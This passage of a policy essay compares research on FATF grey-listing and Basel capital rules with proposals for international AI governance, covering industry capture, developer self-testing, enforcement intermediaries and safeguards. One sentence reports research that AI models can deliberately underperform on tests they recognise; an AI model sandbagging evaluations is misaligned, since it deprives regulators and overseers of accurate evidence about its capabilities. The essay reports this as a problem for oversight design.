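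Findley, Nielson and Sharman later tested banks in *Banking bad?* (2024). They formed real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies looked like a risk for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks reacted to risks linked to a customer's country, but the effects were small. Many were still open to customers who looked like a high risk for financial crime, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The small reaction is more consistent with a modest effect of listing than with a 14 percent fall or no effect.

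### Is there less money laundering?

FATF rates countries' laws and practice separately, and the ratings show that practice lags far behind. In a 2022 review, FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012. The results were much worse for identifying who really owns a company, the weakness that the shell-company experiments exposed. About half of the countries had the necessary laws, and only 9 percent were effective in practice.

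These ratings are still the judgements of assessors, and nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals launder. Morse says that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing, but she calls this a correlation, since the government may be taking other measures against terrorism at the same time. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results are not evidence of less laundering. They warn that some money may move to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies, where authorities see less of it. A fall in recorded inflows could therefore harm a country's economy without making laundering harder for criminals.

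### Who gets listed, and who pays

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), treats FATF as a club of great powers. In his theory, when the great powers agree but weaker states disagree, the great powers write the rules in a small organisation and force them on everyone else. FATF's first blacklisting campaign fits this theory well. In 2000 and 2001, it named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, and none was a member. Drezner argues that those jurisdictions changed their laws because they feared economic coercion.

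Drezner thinks the pressure to comply comes from powerful governments, while Morse thinks it comes mostly from banks acting on their own. The two are hard to separate. For example, the Pacific island of Nauru gave in after a FATF listing, but it was also under an American embargo. Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that governments may comply because they fear the United States and its allies rather than markets.

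The current process is less one-sided than the one Drezner described. FATF now lists members too, but it has never listed a G7 country. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible grades on company ownership. In 2021 Congress required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. The United States stayed off the list under FATF's normal rules, which count failing grades, so one serious gap isn't enough for a listing, even in the world's largest financial system. Morse points out that even if only 1 percent of the money passing through the United States were criminal, the total would be very large.

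Grey-listing hurts poorer countries more. Lagarda and Verastegui found that it cut banking inflows by 2.1 percent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, against 0.9 percent in advanced ones. Small economies can lose access to banking altogether. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, according to Morse, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. She attributes the decline in links between banks partly to FATF, but also to the cost of checking customers and to Basel III.

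Listing can also give governments an excuse to use new powers against their critics. The Philippines passed its terrorist-financing law under FATF pressure in 2012 and later spent nearly four more years on the grey list, until February 2025. *PH exits FATF grey list* (De Quiroz, 2025) asks whether the Philippine government has used FATF's standards to silence activists and development workers.

FATF has partly accepted the complaint about poor countries. In October 2024, it changed its criteria for which countries with bad evaluations to consider for listing. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion in assets, up from $5 billion. It won't normally consider countries the United Nations classes as least developed unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives those it does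 review two years to improve instead of one. The change did not automatically remove countries already on the list, such as Yemen and South Sudan.

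## How have AI governance writers used this research, and what carries over?

Writers who propose AI governance bodies modelled on FATF or the Basel Committee have usually left out the research on who controlled those institutions.

### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketch four possible bodies. One, modelled partly on FATF, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper warns that states could politicise the science of AI risk, but doesn't mention companies doing so. It also says that many non-members adopt FATF's standards because they see this as in their own interests. That claim, sourced to a memorandum from FATF's secretariat, leaves out the pressure that both Morse and Drezner describe.

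*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops a FATF-like design in more detail. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulate AI. Participating countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. Certification could require a country to adopt these trade rules. Governments are normally tempted to leave punishing rule-breakers to others, but under this condition a country that stopped enforcing the rules would risk losing its own certification. The weakness is that a country with a large market could leave and draw others out with it.

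Lall is a co-author of that report, and two of the other co-authors worked at Microsoft. The report calls industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern" and describes one precaution, used by the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic members. Trager and colleagues cite the rise in the share of countries with satisfactory laws as evidence that FATF works, but they concede in a footnote that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

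The law professor Christina Skinner is more critical in a chapter she wrote for Microsoft on financial bodies. She stresses that regulators set up the Basel Committee and FATF without authorisation from national legislatures. The public can't easily learn who sits in their working groups or what interests those people have, which she argues makes capture easy. She gives no evidence that capture has happened, although Lall and Young had published evidence of it 12 years earlier.

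In her chapter in the same collection, Morse calls market enforcement of FATF's standards "extremely effective". But she adds that outside enforcers need clear incentives to punish those who break the rules, a condition that later writers who borrow the idea tend to leave out.

### Proposals from 2026

In May, Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group and later founded Integria AI, proposed a FATF-style system for AI in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026). Countries would agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria about real-world outcomes. Independent panels, including people from the private sector, would then judge whether companies and states complied, and those that did would gain market access. Government officials carry out FATF's evaluations, so AI companies could gain a role in judging compliance that banks don't have in FATF's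 system.

On 17 June, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the proposed body if civil society could take part and its standards were binding.

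The Brookings commentary cites FATF and Basel as proof that such standards can be enforced, but its account of their history is unreliable. It equates non-compliance with FATF's standards with blacklisting, although the United States received failing grades without being put on the black or grey list. It also says the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but the committee dates from 1974. That mistake leaves out Basel II, the accord at the centre of the argument about capture, and keeps only the later reforms. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.

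Hassabis published a fuller plan on 14 July. He based it on FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under a government regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding to the way companies paid the agencies that rated their securities before 2008. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but critics worry that the public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too.

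*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from Basel in the most detail. It proposes that controls on the models developers use internally should tighten as the risks rise. Mehta treats capture as a likely failure and expects developers to game the risk measures, as banks gamed their internal models. The paper wrongly describes the Basel output floor, which is a minimum, as a cap.

| Text | Model from finance | Capture by companies | Use of Lall, Young, Morse, or Case-Ruchala and Nance |
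|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | FATF | Not discussed | None |
| Trager and colleagues | FATF | A constant concern | Lall's 2023 book, but not his work on Basel |
| Skinner, for Microsoft | Basel and FATF | Easy because of secrecy | None |
| Morse, for Microsoft | Basel and FATF | Not discussed | Her own book |
| Wagman | FATF | Not discussed | None |
| Brookings | Basel and FATF | Wary of standards that serve only companies | None |
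| Nguyen and colleagues | FINRA | A central concern | None |
| Mehta | Basel III | A likely failure, with remedies | None |

Some of these gaps are excusable, since opinion pieces rarely cite scholarship and both 2023 papers appeared before Case-Ruchala and Nance challenged Morse's estimate. But the Basel research was available to all of these writers, and it bears directly on who should write and test AI standards.

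### Are developers' own evaluations like internal ratings?

AI developers know their own models best, just as banks knew their borrowers best when Basel II let them use internal ratings. Under the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues describe, either the developer or a third party could assess a new model's risks. Nguyen and colleagues write that outside testers currently see only what a company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

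In some ways AI regulators have a harder job than bank supervisors. A supervisor can eventually compare a bank's estimates with the number of borrowers who defaulted, but AI regulators have no such record for catastrophes that have never happened. Mehta also cites research showing that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, a problem bank supervisors don't face with loans.

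The output floor is also difficult to copy. It depends on a standardised calculation, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Mehta suggests some starting points, including a measure that gives less credit for testing by people who depend on the developer or have limited access to the model:

counted hours = hours worked × independence × access

In his example, the developer's own team works 1,200 hours with full access but has an independence weight of 0.3. An outside contractor works 400 hours, with weights of 0.7 for both independence and access. A government institute works 80 hours and is fully independent but has an access weight of 0.4.

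(1,200 × 0.3 × 1.0) + (400 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (80 × 1.0 × 0.4) = 588 hours

The testers worked 1,680 hours in total, but only 588 count towards an illustrative minimum of 1,000, so the developer would face tighter controls. If both outside groups had full access, 720 hours would count, so a developer gets more credit under the formula for being open.

Mehta chose these weights only as an illustration. Whoever set the real ones would have much the same power as the officials who set Basel's risk weights. Mehta suggests letting developers help set the thresholds for stricter controls, to make the system more legitimate. If Lall is right about Basel II, their involvement is risky unless other groups are involved just as early.

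### Are developers the first movers?

Developers have early access. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same FINRA model, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. The timing doesn't show that Hassabis influenced it, since officials may have started work before he published.

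Microsoft describes a system in which industry standards would come first, and domestic regulation and international governance would build on them. Civil society and academics would contribute, but companies would supply much of the operational knowledge. The companies' early drafting choices could then reach national law and international agreements before most legislators had looked at them. Microsoft also co-chairs a UNESCO business council helping to design the ethical impact assessment called for in UNESCO's recommendation on AI.

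Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research in 10. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals. These are informed opinions and don't show that industry influence changed a particular rule.

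Small banks found out about internal ratings in Basel II too late to stop them, but outsiders have had a chance to respond to Hassabis's plan before governments commit to a text. Nguyen and colleagues published detailed objections within weeks. How far the text changes will show whether outsiders have any influence.

Young's finding that conflict between businesses affects lobbying gives AI governance writers some hope. Companies that build applications on other firms' models want reliable access to those models, and small developers worry about compliance costs that only large ones can afford. Both groups have reasons to oppose rules written to suit the largest developers.

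### Who would act on an AI list?

Morse's mechanism depends on banks, which have their own reasons to avoid customers from listed countries. Mehta points out that AI has no similar market discipline, because developers don't have trading partners who constantly reassess their risk. An AI list would therefore need another intermediary to fill the role that banks play.

Cloud providers are the closest match to banks. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to report chip purchases and refuse computing power to unlicensed developers, or they could lose their own licence. That would give them a reason to check customers, much as the threat of fines does for banks.

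This approach has a gap when developers own their hardware. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres and also sells cloud computing to other companies. If regulators withdrew its licence to develop AI, Google's cloud business would have to cut off the company's own AI developers. A government could still inspect and punish the company, but this would be ordinary regulation, without the independent intermediary that makes FATF's list interesting.

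Chip suppliers could refuse to sell to developers in listed countries, and the supply chain is concentrated enough for a few governments to organise this. But the refusal wouldn't affect chips already delivered. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training it, so a developer could keep using the models it had.

Investors look like the weakest candidate. They could demand higher returns from developers in listed countries, but Case-Ruchala and Nance found no reliable sign that investors do this after a FATF listing.

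Trager and colleagues rely mainly on import bans, which are closer to enforcement in aviation than to the unofficial enforcement Morse describes. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards. Trager and colleagues also cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component were more likely to have their intended effects. But border officials can easily tell where an airline is based, whereas they may not be able to tell which AI model helped make an imported product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

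### Could anyone list the United States or China?

The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a list of countries with weak AI regulation would matter most if it could include those two, but they are also best placed to keep themselves off it. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those states might refuse to join without that influence, but it would let them help judge themselves.

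The cost of enforcement is another obstacle. Banks gave up little business when they stopped serving Nauru, but a country that shut out American AI would lose many of the best models, and its own companies would suffer immediately. Wagman calls an understanding between the United States and China "essential, but not sufficient", and wants a wider coalition such as the G20 to add pressure. But the two countries would hardly need a list to discipline them if they agreed, and few others could afford to enforce one against them if they didn't.

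Regulators in large markets have more leverage over individual companies. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep their access to the European market. American and British regulators used similar leverage to bring about Basel I. For AI, this approach avoids having to list a great power, but countries with small markets would still be following rules that others wrote.

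### Do regulators need the industry's expertise?

Defenders of close cooperation reply, with good reason, that regulators can't write sensible AI rules without developers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people who can test frontier models are scarce and increasingly work for the companies. Rules based on the computing power used in training also have to change as algorithms become more efficient, and developers know most about those improvements. In aviation, governments set the goals and approve the standards, while industry experts work out much of the technical detail, according to the aviation chapter for Microsoft.

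But developers can supply information without controlling the decision. Trager and colleagues explain that regulators could estimate efficiency gains without seeing the algorithms, by using the models' test scores and the computing power used to train them. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but allow only non-industry money to fund defining "safe" and "tested". Separate public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. This arrangement answers much of the concern about expertise, although Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would provide the non-industry money.

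### Which safeguards does the research support?

Lall's work most directly supports the safeguard of bringing outsiders in before the first draft. They would need expertise and money to make use of seats on a committee. An AI standards body could fund technical staff for consumer groups, small developers and countries without large AI industries. These outsiders would need to stay involved until the text is final, because lobbies at Basel also won concessions late in the process.

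Mehta recommends disclosing private meetings between officials and companies. With the meeting dates and successive drafts of a rule, researchers could check whether the rule changed after a particular meeting. At Basel, this took interviews and leaks. Disclosure would still miss some influence, such as McDonough's friendship with the head of the banks' lobby, which would have left little trace in a meeting register.

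Limits on job moves between government and AI companies need to cover both directions. Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, but the results from Haselmann and colleagues suggest that the capture risk comes from people arriving from industry. Mehta partly addresses this by requiring company staff on response teams to step aside from certain cases. Similar rules for officials who used to work at a developer would fit the Basel evidence better than a waiting period alone. A complete ban on hiring from industry would be hard to sustain while so few other people have the skills.

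The history of internal ratings supports independent testing, but testers need access that a company can't withdraw after a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues would have one agreement cover both several years of funding and access to models, including unreleased ones. They also want continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one version of a model is little evidence about the next.

The case for legislative review is more mixed. Informed legislators might block a deal that companies had shaped early, but the American delay over Basel III suggests that a domestic stage can also give companies a second chance to influence it. Reviewing every technical standard would also be slow, so legislators could approve the body's powers with an expiry date and vote periodically on whether to renew them, leaving routine updates to its staff. Mehta suggests such expiry dates to guard against governments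 abusing the system. Renewal votes could also expose capture by companies, but they would give companies regular chances to lobby to close the body.
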